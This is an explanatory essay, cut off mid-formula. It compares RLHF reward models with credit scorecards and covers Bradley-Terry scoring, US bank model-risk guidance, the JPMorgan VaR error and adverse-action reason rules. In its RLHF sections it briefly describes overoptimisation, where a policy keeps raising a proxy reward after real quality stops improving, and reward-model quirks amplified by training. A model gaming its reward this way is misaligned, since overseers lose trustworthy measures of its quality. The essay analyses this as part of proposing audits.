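# Auditing reward models before reinforcement learning: what consumer-credit practice offers and whether its explanation rules have worked

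## What reward models and credit scores have in common

A reward model is a machine-learning model that gives a numerical score to any answer a language model might write to a prompt. Developers train it on people's judgements of earlier answers, then use its scores to train the language model further. This method, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), became famous through ChatGPT. A credit score is an older number of a similar kind. A lender, or a company that serves lenders, fits a formula to past borrowers' records and uses it to rank new applicants by how likely they are to repay.

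Reward models have had much less official scrutiny than credit scores, which have been under it for decades. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023) observed in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* that developers had rarely released their reward models or evaluated them rigorously, although developers and outsiders test the finished language models heavily, through internal checks and public events such as the attack sessions at the DEF CON hacker conference. Outsiders can attack a closed chatbot by typing prompts into it, but they cannot try out texts on a private reward model, which the company may use again to train its next system. In *Growing needs for accessing state-of-the-art reward models*, published earlier in Interconnects, Lambert asked OpenAI, Anthropic or another laboratory to give researchers this access.

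Reward models have received somewhat more attention since then. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) dates the academic literature on reward modelling to 2024 and lists more than a dozen benchmarks that followed the first one, RewardBench. But in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) still wrote that reward models get less attention than the language models they shape.

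### Learning a score from pairs of answers

Developers train reward models on comparisons between answers. A language model writes two answers to the same prompt, and a person marks the better one. For InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT, annotators ranked four to nine answers at a time for about 33,000 prompts, and the developers split each ranking into pairs. To build the reward model, developers usually take an existing language model and attach a small output layer that produces a single number. Reward models range from 350 million to 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026).

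The annotators never state how good an answer is, only which of two they prefer, so the developers need a rule that connects scores to choices. The usual rule is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that dates from 1952. If answer A has the score rA and answer B the score rB, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of 1 raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to about 73%, a lead of 2 to about 88%, and a lead of 3 to about 95%. Training adjusts the parameters until the formula assigns high probability to the choices people made. The penalty for each pair is the negative logarithm of that probability. It is about 0.31 if the preferred answer leads by 1 and about 1.31 if it trails by 1, so pairs in the wrong order influence the parameters most.

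Only the difference between the scores enters the formula, so adding 10 to both leaves the probability at 73%. *Poolwise* (2026) gives a short proof that adding the same quantity to the scores of all answers to a prompt, even if that quantity differs from prompt to prompt, does not change the training penalty, the accuracy on pairs or the ranking of answers within a prompt. A score of 4 for a poem and 2 for an answer about tax is therefore no evidence that the poem is better. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) concludes that developers should judge a reward model by its accuracy on fresh pairs, its calibration and its effects in use, and should not read the raw score as an absolute measure of worth. Scores can be shifted in this way because the model is trained on pairs. A scorer fitted to numerical ratings, say from 1 to 5, is penalized when its average for a prompt differs from the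 raters' average. For the ordinary reward model, the thing to explain is the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt.

It is less settled how much the size of the difference between scores matters. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, 2024) argues that a reward model only has to put answers in the right order, and that Bradley-Terry is one of several ways to do this. Order is enough for best-of-n sampling, where developers generate n answers and keep the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, the size of the gap also matters because it affects how strongly training reinforces the higher-scoring answer.

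### How reinforcement learning uses the score

During reinforcement learning, the language model being trained, called the policy, writes answers to prompts, and the reward model scores each answer. An algorithm then changes the policy's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring answers less likely. The updated policy then writes new answers, and the process repeats. One widely used algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization, samples several answers to a prompt and compares each score with the group's average. If four answers score 2, 1, 0.5 and 0.5, the average is 1, so training encourages the answer that scored 2 and discourages the two that scored 0.5. Adding 10 to all four scores would not change the training here either, because the average would also rise by 10.

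Developers normally maximise the average reward minus a penalty, which is β times the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the model it started as. A larger β keeps the policy closer to that model but limits how much it can raise the reward. Lambert explains that developers use the penalty because the reward is at best a stand-in for what people want, and a policy can keep raising it after real quality has stopped improving, a failure called overoptimisation.

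### A credit scorecard

Credit scoring began in the late 1950s in the credit departments of large stores and at finance companies. The Federal Reserve's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring and Its Effects* (2007) describes how a model builder makes a traditional scorecard. The builder collects past credit records and turns them into "characteristics", such as the number of recent credit applications. As a rule of thumb, the records should include at least 1,500 defaults. The builder then uses a statistical procedure to select the useful characteristics, typically eight to fifteen, and assign points to each range of values. An applicant's score is the sum of their points.

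The Federal Reserve built three scorecards of its own for that study and published the points. The largest, which covered 55.6% of the people it could score, has eight characteristics. Here they are for two invented applicants:

| Characteristic | Applicant A | Points | Applicant B | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time since last missed payment | none recorded | 485 | 6–9 months | 366 |
| Longest delay in paying, ever | none recorded | −24 | under 60 days | 0 |
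| Share of revolving credit in use | 5% | 0 | 80% | −99 |
| Non-instalment accounts more than half used | 0 | 0 | 2 | −20 |
| Credit inquiries | 1 | −6 | 4 | −16 |
| Open personal finance loans | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total credit on open accounts | $50,000 | 47 | $20,000 | 35 |
| Average age of accounts | 110 months | 164 | 30 months | 104 |
| **Sum** | | **666** | | **370** |

Suppose a lender sets its cut-off at 500 of these points, so A gets the loan and B does not. The formula plays no part in choosing the cut-off, which, according to the FDIC's *Risk Management Examination Manual for Credit Card Activities* (2007), each bank sets to match its appetite for risk.

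Anyone can check the arithmetic and see that the missed payment and heavy card use account for most of B's shortfall. But a single row can mislead when read alone, because the builder estimates all the weights jointly. For example, A loses 24 points for having no late payment on record, which looks absurd but makes sense when read together with the row above it.

The builder usually fits the table's points by logistic regression, which relates a weighted sum to the logarithm of the odds that a borrower will repay. Training a reward model with Bradley-Terry is also logistic regression, applied to the difference between two answers' scores. A credit score can have a cut-off because it predicts whether a single borrower will repay. An ordinary reward score has no cut-off that holds across prompts, because the model is trained to predict which of two answers to the same prompt will be preferred.

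### Rubrics and AI judges

A trained scorer is no longer the only source of reward. For mathematics and code, a program can often check the answer. For open-ended work, many developers now ask a second language model to judge the response, with or without a rubric, which is a written list of criteria for the particular prompt. Lambert reproduces a rubric for a request to suggest five obscure artefacts for a museum exhibition. Its ten items range from countable requirements, such as exactly five artefacts, to vague ones, such as language that stimulates curiosity. In another scheme, the rubric's writer gives each item a weight from 1 to 5, with negative weights for common mistakes.

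Such a rubric looks much like a scorecard, and *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) recommends rubrics for a similar reason, because they break a judgement into parts that people can audit. But while a credit record fills in each row of a scorecard, a language model judges whether an answer "stimulates curiosity", and the basis for that judgement may be as obscure as any reward model's. *Autorubric* (2026) notes that rubric rewards are interpretable, but that no program can verify them as it can a sum. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained the same small model on medical and scientific questions with five different judges, and the choice of judge alone produced a substantial spread in scores.

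Developers also use AI judges one step earlier, to choose between answers in place of human annotators. In constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic, a language model picks the better of two answers based on written principles, and developers train an ordinary reward model on its choices. They use AI judges largely because they are cheaper. Lambert puts the price of one human preference at a dollar or more in 2026 and that of one AI preference at under a cent. Lambert also describes human data as noisy but with little bias, and AI data as biased but with little noise. Consistent bias is harder for an auditor to deal with than noise, because collecting more data of the same kind won't average it out.

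The boundary between judge and trained scorer is not firm either. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) replaced a large judge that writes out its verdicts with a probe, a light classifier on top of a model with 1.7 billion parameters. Training with the probe raised the policy's rubric score on science questions from 0.232 to 0.643. Training with the larger judge reached 0.594 and took 10.7 times as much judging time. People can still read the rubric in such a system, but a trained scorer again decides whether an answer meets each criterion.

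### Where the comparison holds

Reward models and credit scores both reduce something complicated to a single number, using correlations learned from past data. This makes them prone to proxy features, which affect the score because they tend to accompany something else. The term "proxy feature" has two senses, which call for different remedies.

In credit scoring, the concern is that a feature may stand in for something the lender may not use. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act barred lenders from scoring on race, religion, sex or marital status at the time of the Federal Reserve's 2007 study, and it still does as of December 2026, but a postcode can carry much of the same information. *Findings on Differential Effect*, a chapter of that study, tested for this by re-estimating the scoring model in a demographically neutral setting. If a feature's weight changed, part of its original weight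 had reflected group membership.

In reward modelling, the usual worry is a feature that stands in for something the developer wants but cannot measure directly. For example, longer answers are often better, so a reward model can learn to reward length. *Reward Auditor* (2025) made controlled changes to prompts and answers and found that stylistic changes to the answer, such as replacing words with synonyms, exposed more and larger weaknesses than changes to the prompt. It suggests this is because some of these models respond more to surface wording than to meaning.

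The credit sense also applies to reward models. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian (2025) had ten open reward models score every possible one-token answer to value-laden prompts (a token is a word or part of one). The models differed widely, gave different scores depending on how the question was framed, and encoded biases towards certain identity groups, possibly as a side effect of training for harmlessness.

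Errors in both credit scores and reward models can affect many people. Fair Isaac, the company behind the FICO score, estimated in 2007 that its scores were used in more than 10 billion credit decisions a year. A reward model makes no decisions about particular people, but its errors can pass into a language model with millions of users. Credit models are also becoming more opaque, which makes them more like reward models. An eight-row table is easy to read, but lenders now also use machine-learning models, and FinRegLab's *Framework for Managing Machine Learning Models* (2026) has a chapter on the difficulty of extracting reasons for refusal from them.

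### Where it breaks down, and what an audit would require

A credit score can be checked against whether the borrower repays, a kind of check that reward models mostly lack. Builders of general-purpose scores compare credit records taken 18 to 24 months apart. By Fair Isaac's figures, about 40% of new accounts for people who scored below 520 on the FICO scale (300 to 850) had serious repayment problems, against under 1% for people at 760 or more. The check is incomplete because a lender never sees how the applicants it refused would have repaid. Developers test a reward model mainly on more judgements of the kind that trained it. In the studies Lambert and colleagues reviewed, reward models agreed with people roughly 60 to 75% of the time. Where they disagreed, no later event shows which was right, unless the answer has a checkable result.

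US law, as of December 2026, entitles a refused credit applicant to an adverse action notice, which contains either the reasons for the refusal or a statement of the right to ask for them. A low-scoring answer has no interests, and the eventual users, whom the reward model does affect, never see its score. An explanation of a reward is instead for the developer or auditor who wants to find a fault before training passes it on to the language model.

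The most important difference for an audit is how much applicants and policies can do to raise their scores. An applicant can pay down a card before applying, but has few other options and gets little feedback. A policy goes through thousands or even millions of rounds of training, and each round shifts its parameters towards whatever scored well. A quirk in the reward model that affects one answer in ten thousand in the test data may be common in the policy's output by the end of training. Good average accuracy on ordinary answers is therefore weaker evidence that a reward model is sound than that a scorecard is.

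An audit before reinforcement learning could take four requirements from credit practice. The developer would have to give reasons for individual score differences, as a lender gives reasons for a refusal. It would also have to measure how much the score moves when only a proxy feature changes. Third, it would have to document the reward model, including the language model underneath. Christian and colleagues found that reward models built on Meta's Llama favoured words of "agency" and those built on Google's Gemma favoured words of "communion", even with identical preference data and training. Finally, people who did not build the reward model would have to validate it. Under the prevailing standard that Lambert and colleagues described in 2023, a reward model counts as good if the language model trained on it turns out well, which nobody can check until training is over.

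## The US bank guidance on model risk, from 2011 to its replacement in 2026

US bank regulators have written at length about how people who did not build a model should check it. In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued joint guidance on the risks of relying on models (SR 11-7 at the Federal Reserve, Bulletin 2011-12 at the OCC). The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) adopted the guidance in June 2017 with technical changes, according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that withdrew it. On 17 April 2026 the three agencies replaced it with a shorter and looser text, so the 2011 version is not in force as of December 2026. The 2011 version is still more useful for designing an audit, because it spells out the checks.

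### Models, errors and misuse

The FDIC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2024), a copy of the 2011 text as the FDIC adopted it, defines a model as a quantitative method that applies statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories and assumptions to turn input data into quantitative estimates. A model has one component that takes in data, one that processes them and one that reports the result in a form people can use. This definition clearly covers a credit scorecard, and it also covers a method whose inputs are partly or wholly expert judgement, as long as the output is a number. It would also cover a reward model, or a language model that grades answers against a rubric, though the guidance applied only to banks.

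The regulators saw two main sources of model risk. A model may contain errors, anywhere from the choice of sample to the computer code, or a bank may use a sound model for the wrong purpose. A scorecard built on credit-card customers may rank them well but give misleading results when a lender applies it to small businesses. A bank can also end up misusing a model without choosing to, when customers' behaviour drifts away from that in the sample.

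Misuse is the harder of the two to deal with for reward models. The policy's answers change throughout training, so every run uses the reward model, to some degree, outside the environment its developers designed it for.

The FDIC text also covers risk across several models, because models that share data or assumptions can fail together. A developer who averages three reward models as a safeguard has less protection than it seems if all three were built from the same language model.

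### Effective challenge

The Federal Reserve called "effective challenge" a guiding principle of the 2011 guidance. It means critical analysis by objective, informed people who can identify a model's limitations and get the model changed. The regulators said it depends on incentives, competence and influence. A reviewer has the wrong incentives if their bonus depends on the launch of a new scorecard, lacks competence if they cannot follow the statistics, and lacks influence if nobody has to respond to their findings.

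According to the OCC (2011), validators should generally have no role in building or using the model and no stake in whether it passes. Developers could do some of the testing themselves, provided an independent party reviewed their work critically and added to it. The OCC gave more weight to results than to reporting structure. One sign that validators had influence was a record of cases in which the bank had changed a model, or its use of one, because of validation.

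The people who use a model are a weaker check on it. They rarely question a result that favours them, and may conclude that the model is sound because its results look good for the business. A lending manager, for example, will probably complain sooner about a scorecard that rejects good customers than about one that accepts bad ones.

The 2011 text also said that if validators found significant deficiencies, the bank should not use the model, or should use it only under very tight constraints, until the deficiencies were fixed. If they could not be fixed within the model's framework, the bank should reject the model.

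### The three parts of validation

Validation began with a review of conceptual soundness, meaning the model's design and the evidence for it. A reviewer of the eight-row scorecard in the previous section would ask why the builder chose those eight characteristics, whether the people in the sample resemble the bank's own applicants, and why one row takes 24 points from people with no late payment on record. The builder also had to identify, justify and document any data proxies, which are data that stand in for something the bank could not obtain.

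This part also included sensitivity analysis. The tester changes an input slightly and checks that the output moves by a reasonable amount, because a large jump can indicate an unstable model. Changing several inputs together can reveal interactions that no single change would show. Testing extreme values helps find where the model stops working.

Ongoing monitoring started when the bank put the model into use. The bank had to verify that the data feeding the model were still accurate, that only approved people could change the code, and that every change was recorded. The OCC singled out spreadsheets as particularly prone to error. The bank also had to compare the model with a benchmark, which for a credit score might be a vendor's score or data from a credit bureau, and investigate any disagreement. Agreement was evidence in favour of the model, but the OCC warned against taking too much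 reassurance from it.

Monitoring also covered overrides, where staff set the model's output aside, such as when a loan officer approves an applicant who scored below the cut-off. If officers override the score often, or if doing so consistently leads to better results, the model probably needs rebuilding. Banks were to review each model at least once a year.

The last part, outcomes analysis, compares the model's output with what happened, which for a credit score means whether borrowers repaid. The OCC distinguished tests of ranking from tests of forecasts. A scorecard can pass the first and fail the second if it puts borrowers in the right order but predicts that 2% of a group will default when 6% do. The lender would still know which applicants are safer, but would price their loans badly.

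The main form of outcomes analysis is back-testing, which uses outcomes from a period not used to build the model. The OCC said that good results on a holdout sample (data set aside during development) were no substitute for back-testing. A bank whose score forecast default over two years therefore had to wait two years for a full test. In the meantime, it was expected to track early warning signs, such as payments missed in the first few months of a loan. When a bank revised a model, it was expected to test the old and new versions against the same outcomes.

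When a bank lacked the data for such tests, the OCC asked for more attention to the model's limitations, a clear warning to senior management, and other controls to make up for the uncertainty. Developers of reward models lack such data for most of what the models score.

### What an outsider had to be able to learn

The 2011 text required documentation detailed enough for "parties unfamiliar with a model" to understand how the model works, what it assumes and what its limits are. The OCC recognised that developers who know a model well may see little value in documenting it, and told banks to give them incentives to do so. Banks also had to keep an inventory of their models, including recently retired ones. Each entry was to give the model's purpose, any restrictions on its use, the people responsible and the dates of past and planned validation. The OCC also thought it useful to list inputs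 and underlying components, which could themselves be models.

Many banks buy scores from outside companies that keep the formula secret. The OCC expected those companies to supply evidence about design, testing and limitations, and the bank to validate its own use of the product. A bank without access to the code could rely more on sensitivity analysis and benchmarking, since both need only inputs and outputs. Anyone who can query a reward model without seeing its parameters can use the same methods.

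The OCC had addressed credit scores specifically much earlier, in Bulletin 1997-24, where it asked banks to track overrides and check that a scoring model still separated good borrowers from bad among the people it was scoring. In the appendix, which also dealt with discrimination, the OCC said that a characteristic should have an understandable relationship to creditworthiness as well as a statistical link to repayment. The 2011 guidance had no such test for individual variables, but the test would be useful for reward models, because a preference for longer answers may predict annotators' choices very well without having a good reason behind it.

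### The replacement of April 2026

The OCC's 2026 bulletin withdrew Bulletin 2011-12, along with the 1997 bulletin on credit scoring and its appendix, an examiners' handbook on model risk, and a 2021 statement on models used against money laundering. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2) replaced SR 11-7 and its version of the 2021 statement. The agencies attributed the change to fifteen years of supervisory experience, industry comments and advances in modelling.

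The new definition is narrower. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, the text all three agencies issued, limits models to "complex" quantitative methods. It excludes simple arithmetic, such as a spreadsheet sum, and rule-based software with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it. A credit scorecard probably still qualifies because its points come from a statistical procedure, even though applying them is only addition. But the agencies did not say how complex a method has to be. They also dropped the sentence that included methods based on expert judgement.

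The 2026 guidance keeps much of the 2011 structure, including the three parts of validation. It also keeps effective challenge, but with expertise, independence and organisational standing in place of competence, incentives and influence. For models whose theory is hard to evaluate, the agencies now suggest measures of interpretability or comparison with other models, which suits machine learning better than the 2011 wording did.

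The 2026 guidance mostly cuts detail from the 2011 version. It drops the annual review and the passages on sensitivity analysis, data proxies and overrides. It also reduces the long section on documentation to two sentences about its benefits, neither of which mentions readers unfamiliar with the model. Validation still generally comes before first use, but the agencies now give "an urgent business need" as a reason to use a model before validation is complete, with closer monitoring or limits on use in the meantime. An AI developer competing to release a model quickly could nearly always claim such a need.

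The agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It is relevant to smaller banks only if they have significant exposure to model risk, for instance because they use many complex models. The FDIC's 2017 version set the threshold at $1 billion.

The most quoted change concerns enforcement. The new text contains no enforceable standards, and the agencies state that non-compliance will not lead to supervisory criticism, the formal findings through which examiners press a bank to fix a problem. A footnote adds that the agencies may still act if poor management of model risk leads to a violation of law or to unsafe or unsound practices. The FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026) makes the same point by saying that non-compliance "alone" brings no criticism. The footnote also refers to rules from 2021 in which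 the agencies had already said that they would not criticise banks merely for departing from guidance.

Another footnote excludes generative AI, which produces text or other content, and agentic AI, which acts with some autonomy, because both are new and changing fast. Other kinds of AI remain covered. A reward model falls between the excluded and covered kinds, since it produces only a number but is used to train a generative system.

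The agencies promised to issue a request for information "in the near future" on how banks use AI. On 9 July, *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), from the consulting firm CRA, still described the request as planned, and there was no public sign of it by early December.

The OCC has partly filled the gap on its own. Its bulletin of 4 November, *Super Intelligence* (2026), announced a framework for examiners. "Super intelligence" is the federal government's new name for AI, following an executive order. The framework (OCC, 2026) covers credit decisions among other uses and advises examiners to give more weight to the consequences of a failure than to technical sophistication. A simple rule-based program that can send payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank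 Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, notes that some model-risk principles may be instructive, but that banks may adapt how often and how independently they run checks, and that the framework sets no enforceable standards.

### Relief or loss of force

Banks' advisers have mostly presented the 2026 change as relief. Sullivan & Cromwell's *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) described it as a principles-based revision that gives banks more flexibility. There is some evidence that the old guidance was being treated as a checklist. In 2025 the OCC had to clarify that it did not require community banks to validate their models every year. Annual reviews of trivial models leave validators less time for the models that could harm the bank.

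The other reading is that the guidance has lost its force, especially for AI. American Banker's *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* argued that the agencies had left bankers to sort out many AI problems themselves. On a related dispute, Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reported that in October the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee had urged regulators to scrap recent policies that make it harder to criticise banks, though that request concerned supervision in general.

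How much force the guidance has lost depends on what examiners do. KPMG's *Model Risk Management Revised Interagency Guidance* advised that banks can still face criticism when weak risk management leads to unsafe practices or broken laws. Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes (2026), in *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say*, reported that the Federal Reserve and two other US regulators were questioning banks about advanced AI, including whether they could control increasingly autonomous systems. But examiners now have less basis for objecting to a poor validation before it causes trouble, which is when validation is supposed to be useful.

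### Whether validation catches errors

All this matters less if validation does not find errors, and there is little public evidence that it does. The regulators cited experience in both 2011 and 2026 but gave no figures for how many errors validators find or miss. Banks generally keep validation reports confidential, so the errors that validators catch stay private. Errors that cost billions become public, so the known cases probably make validation look worse than it is.

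The best-documented failure happened at JPMorgan Chase, nine months after the 2011 guidance came out. The bank's Chief Investment Office lost at least $6.2 billion in 2012 on credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on the risk that companies default. The bank limited its risk partly by using value at risk (VaR), an estimate of the loss that a portfolio should exceed on only about one day in twenty. In January 2012 the office's growing VaR helped push the whole bank over its VaR limit, and at the end of the month the office switched to a new VaR model. The US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations found in its March 2013 report, *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades*, that the switch had halved the office's VaR, from $132 million to $66 million.

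The bank's own task force described the review of that model in January 2013. The model ran on a series of spreadsheets, and staff copied data from one to another by hand. One formula was meant to divide the change in a rate by the average of the old and new rates, but it divided by their sum, which is twice the average. This halved every change the formula calculated and made the portfolio look less volatile than it was. For a rise from 1.0 to 1.1, the formula would give about 4.8% instead of about 9.5%. The task force could not establish how much of the fall in VaR came from this error and how much from the new method.

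JPMorgan's separate model review group approved this model. The group concentrated on the method and on test results supplied by the investment office, and it required only limited back-testing. It did not compare the new model's results with the old one's, reasoning that the new model was more sophisticated and therefore more accurate. The reviewers noticed that the manual spreadsheets were prone to error and approved the model on condition that the office automate the process, but nobody checked whether it had. According to the Senate report, in early 2012 another of the bank's risk measures projected a possible yearly loss of $6.3 billion, and a risk manager in the office dismissed the figure as "garbage".

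The 2011 guidance included nearly every check the reviewers skipped, such as testing the old and new models in parallel, and it warned about spreadsheets. So a written standard and a separate review group do not guarantee effective challenge, particularly when the people who want the new model benefit from its numbers. The case is weaker evidence about whether the checks work when someone carries them out. Testing both models against the portfolio's actual gains and losses, which the bank had every day, would probably have raised doubts about the new one.

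### The same questions for a reward model

| Element of the 2011 guidance | Question about a reward model |
|---|---|
| Definition and inventory | Which trained scorers, AI judges and rubrics feed into the reward, and which language model is each built on? |
| Risk of error | Do the preference labels, the data processing and the training code contain mistakes, such as pairs with the labels swapped? |
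| Risk of misuse | Which prompts and answers did the developers train it on, and how far from them will the policy move? |
| Effective challenge | Who outside the reward team can stop the training run, and has anyone ever done so? |
| Conceptual soundness | Why should these annotators' choices reflect what the developer wants, and how much does the score change when only a proxy feature changes? |
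| Ongoing monitoring | When people read the highest-scoring answers during training, how often do they disagree with the score? |
| Outcomes analysis | Did the higher-scoring answer turn out to be better? |
| Documentation | Could a stranger learn from the documents what the model rewards and where it fails? |

Most of these questions apply to reward models with little change. A developer could answer all but two of them before reinforcement learning begins. Monitoring cannot start until the policy produces answers, just as a bank cannot start monitoring until it makes its first loans.

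Outcomes analysis is the harder exception because most answers have no checkable result comparable to loan repayment. The usual substitute is fresh human judgements. These resemble a lender's holdout sample because they come from the same kind of source as the training data and may have the same faults. If the original annotators favoured confident answers, new annotators probably will too, and the reward model will pass the test despite that bias.

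The OCC's advice for missing outcome data is then the nearest thing to a rule. A developer who applied it to a reward model would record which kinds of prompts have no independent test, tell whoever approves the training run, and limit the model's use accordingly. One such limit already exists in the penalty that keeps the policy close to its starting model. The developer could strengthen it for prompts on which nobody can check the reward.

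## The notice a lender must send when it refuses credit

Validation tests a model as a whole, but a refused applicant wants to know why the model gave them a low score. US law has required lenders to answer that question since 1976, when Congress amended the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA). Lenders therefore have fifty years' experience of explaining individual scores, and an audit of a reward model would first require the same kind of explanation.

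### Principal reasons

A lender must send a notice when it takes "adverse action", which includes refusing credit, closing an account, worsening one customer's terms and declining to raise a credit limit. Regulation B, which implements ECOA, gives the lender 30 days from a complete application to tell the applicant its decision. The lender can send its reasons for a refusal with the decision or only on request, but they must be specific. It can't simply say that the applicant missed the qualifying score or fell short of internal standards.

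The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for the regulation, gives most of the detail in its official interpretation. Under the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", and the lender may not leave out any principal reason. A lender that turns down a car loan because of the car's age has to say so, even if the applicant cannot see how that relates to repayment. If an applicant passes the scoring stage and a loan officer then refuses the loan, the reasons must come from the officer's review. The lender does not have to give a fixed number of reasons, but the CFPB thinks more than four are unlikely to help.

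The lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted. It may write "length of residence" without adding that the applicant had moved in too recently. The applicant learns which factors mattered, but not the direction or size of their effect, or how close the application came to approval.

The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) separately requires a lender that relied on a credit score to disclose the score and up to four key factors that lowered it (five if the number of credit inquiries is one of them), in order of their effect. Disclosing these factors does not satisfy ECOA, because they explain the score and not the lender's decision. For example, a lender may have refused an applicant with a decent score because of low income, which is not in a credit report.

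### Deterring discrimination and teaching applicants

*Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act*, an article in the Federal Reserve journal *Consumer Compliance Outlook*, quotes the 1976 Senate report on the purpose of the notices. The senators expected that lenders would discriminate less if they had to explain their decisions. They also expected applicants to learn from the reasons they were given, such as too recent a job change or too much debt, and to correct any mistakes in the lender's information.

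The notice is meant to deter discrimination and to help applicants do better next time, and the lender may need to give different reasons for each purpose. To deter discrimination, the lender must disclose whatever drove the decision, including things the applicant can never change. An applicant who wants to do better next time needs to know which factors they can change.

Deterrence also works mainly against lenders who use a forbidden characteristic directly, as Shanklin, Němeček and Biega point out in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026). If a model has learned to use postcode as a proxy for race, the lender can accurately give postcode as the reason on the notice.

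### The circulars on complex algorithms

Machine-learning models made it harder for lenders to know why they had refused credit. In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (May 2022), the CFPB stated that lenders may not use a model if its complexity prevents them from giving specific and accurate reasons for a refusal. In a footnote, it added that lenders using post-hoc explanation methods, which approximate what drove a model's output after the fact, must be able to validate those approximations. It warned that this might be impossible for less interpretable models. FinRegLab later checked the explanations produced by commercial tools.

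The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) said that a lender using the checklist of common reasons in Regulation B's sample notice could not tick the nearest box if its real reason was missing. If a model had marked an applicant down for their profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably not be an adequate reason. If a lender cut a customer's credit limit because of where they shopped, "purchasing history" would probably be too vague. The shopping example had a precedent in 2008, when the Federal Trade Commission alleged that the lender CompuCredit had reduced credit lines partly because customers used their cards at places such as pawn shops and night clubs.

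The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with 65 other guidance documents, and neither is in force as of December 2026. In *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025), the CFPB gave general reasons, mainly that it now wanted to issue guidance only where it was necessary and reduced the burden on companies. It did not argue that either circular had misread the law, and it described the withdrawal as "not necessarily final".

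The underlying duty still binds lenders. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC) publishes legal guides for lawyers who represent consumers. NCLC (2025) stressed that the withdrawal had not changed the statutes, the regulations or the official interpretations, which the agency cannot discard as easily because it adopted them after public consultation. In April 2026, the CFPB issued a rule, effective 21 July, that removed the effects test from Regulation B. Under that test, a neutral practice could be unlawful if it harmed a protected group without sufficient justification. Shanklin and colleagues confirm that the rule left the notice requirements in place.

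The rule that lenders must give accurate reasons, whatever kind of model they use, therefore rests on the regulation and its interpretation, as it did before 2022. Enforcement is weaker, since the CFPB announced that it was cutting its own enforcement back to what statutes require and leaving more to other federal agencies and the states. Refused applicants can also sue, and their lawyers can still use the reasoning in the withdrawn circulars.

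### Points lost on a scorecard

Regulation B does not prescribe a method for finding the principal reasons, but the official interpretation gives two examples. In both, the lender picks the factors on which the applicant's points fall furthest below the average. That average can be for all applicants or only for those who scored at or slightly above the pass mark.

In the earlier scorecard example, applicant B scored 370 points, below the cut-off of 500. The table compares B with applicant A, who scored 666, and with an invented average for applicants just above the cut-off.

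| Characteristic | B's points | Borderline average | B's loss against borderline average | B's loss against A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time since last missed payment | 366 | 400 | 34 | 119 |
| Longest delay in paying, ever | 0 | −10 | −10 | −24 |
| Share of revolving credit in use | −99 | −50 | 49 | 99 |
| Non-instalment accounts more than half used | −20 | −12 | 8 | 20 |
| Credit inquiries | −16 | −12 | 4 | 10 |
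| Open personal finance loans | 0 | −5 | −5 | 0 |
| Total credit on open accounts | 35 | 40 | 5 | 12 |
| Average age of accounts | 104 | 150 | 46 | 60 |
| **Sum** | **370** | **501** | **131** | **296** |

If the lender gives two reasons and compares B with A, it will cite the missed payment and the heavy card use. If it compares B with borderline applicants, it will cite the card use and the age of the accounts. The arithmetic is right both times, and the reasons differ only because the lender has changed the reference, the case it compares the applicant with. If the lender gave four reasons, the two notices would list the same factors.

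### Shapley values

Subtraction works on a scorecard because the points for each row don't depend on the other rows. In a machine-learning model, the effect of one factor may depend on another. Heavy card use might matter little for someone with a twenty-year credit history and a great deal for someone with a one-year history, so neither factor has a fixed number of points to subtract.

*Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (Nair, Feng and colleagues, 2022) proposes a solution for this case. The procedure comes from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley devised it in 1953 to divide the gains of a joint effort among the players. The researchers worked at the bank Wells Fargo, which later applied for a patent on the procedure.

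The lender first picks a reference applicant whom the model would approve. It measures risk as the log-odds of default, f = ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the predicted probability of default, so a higher f is worse. Starting from the reference, it switches the factors one at a time to the refused applicant's values and notes how much f changes at each step. The size of a step can depend on what has already been switched, so the lender averages each factor's step over all possible orders. With two factors, where D stands for the denied applicant's value and R for the reference's:

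share of factor 1 = ½ [f(D, R) − f(R, R)] + ½ [f(D, D) − f(R, D)]

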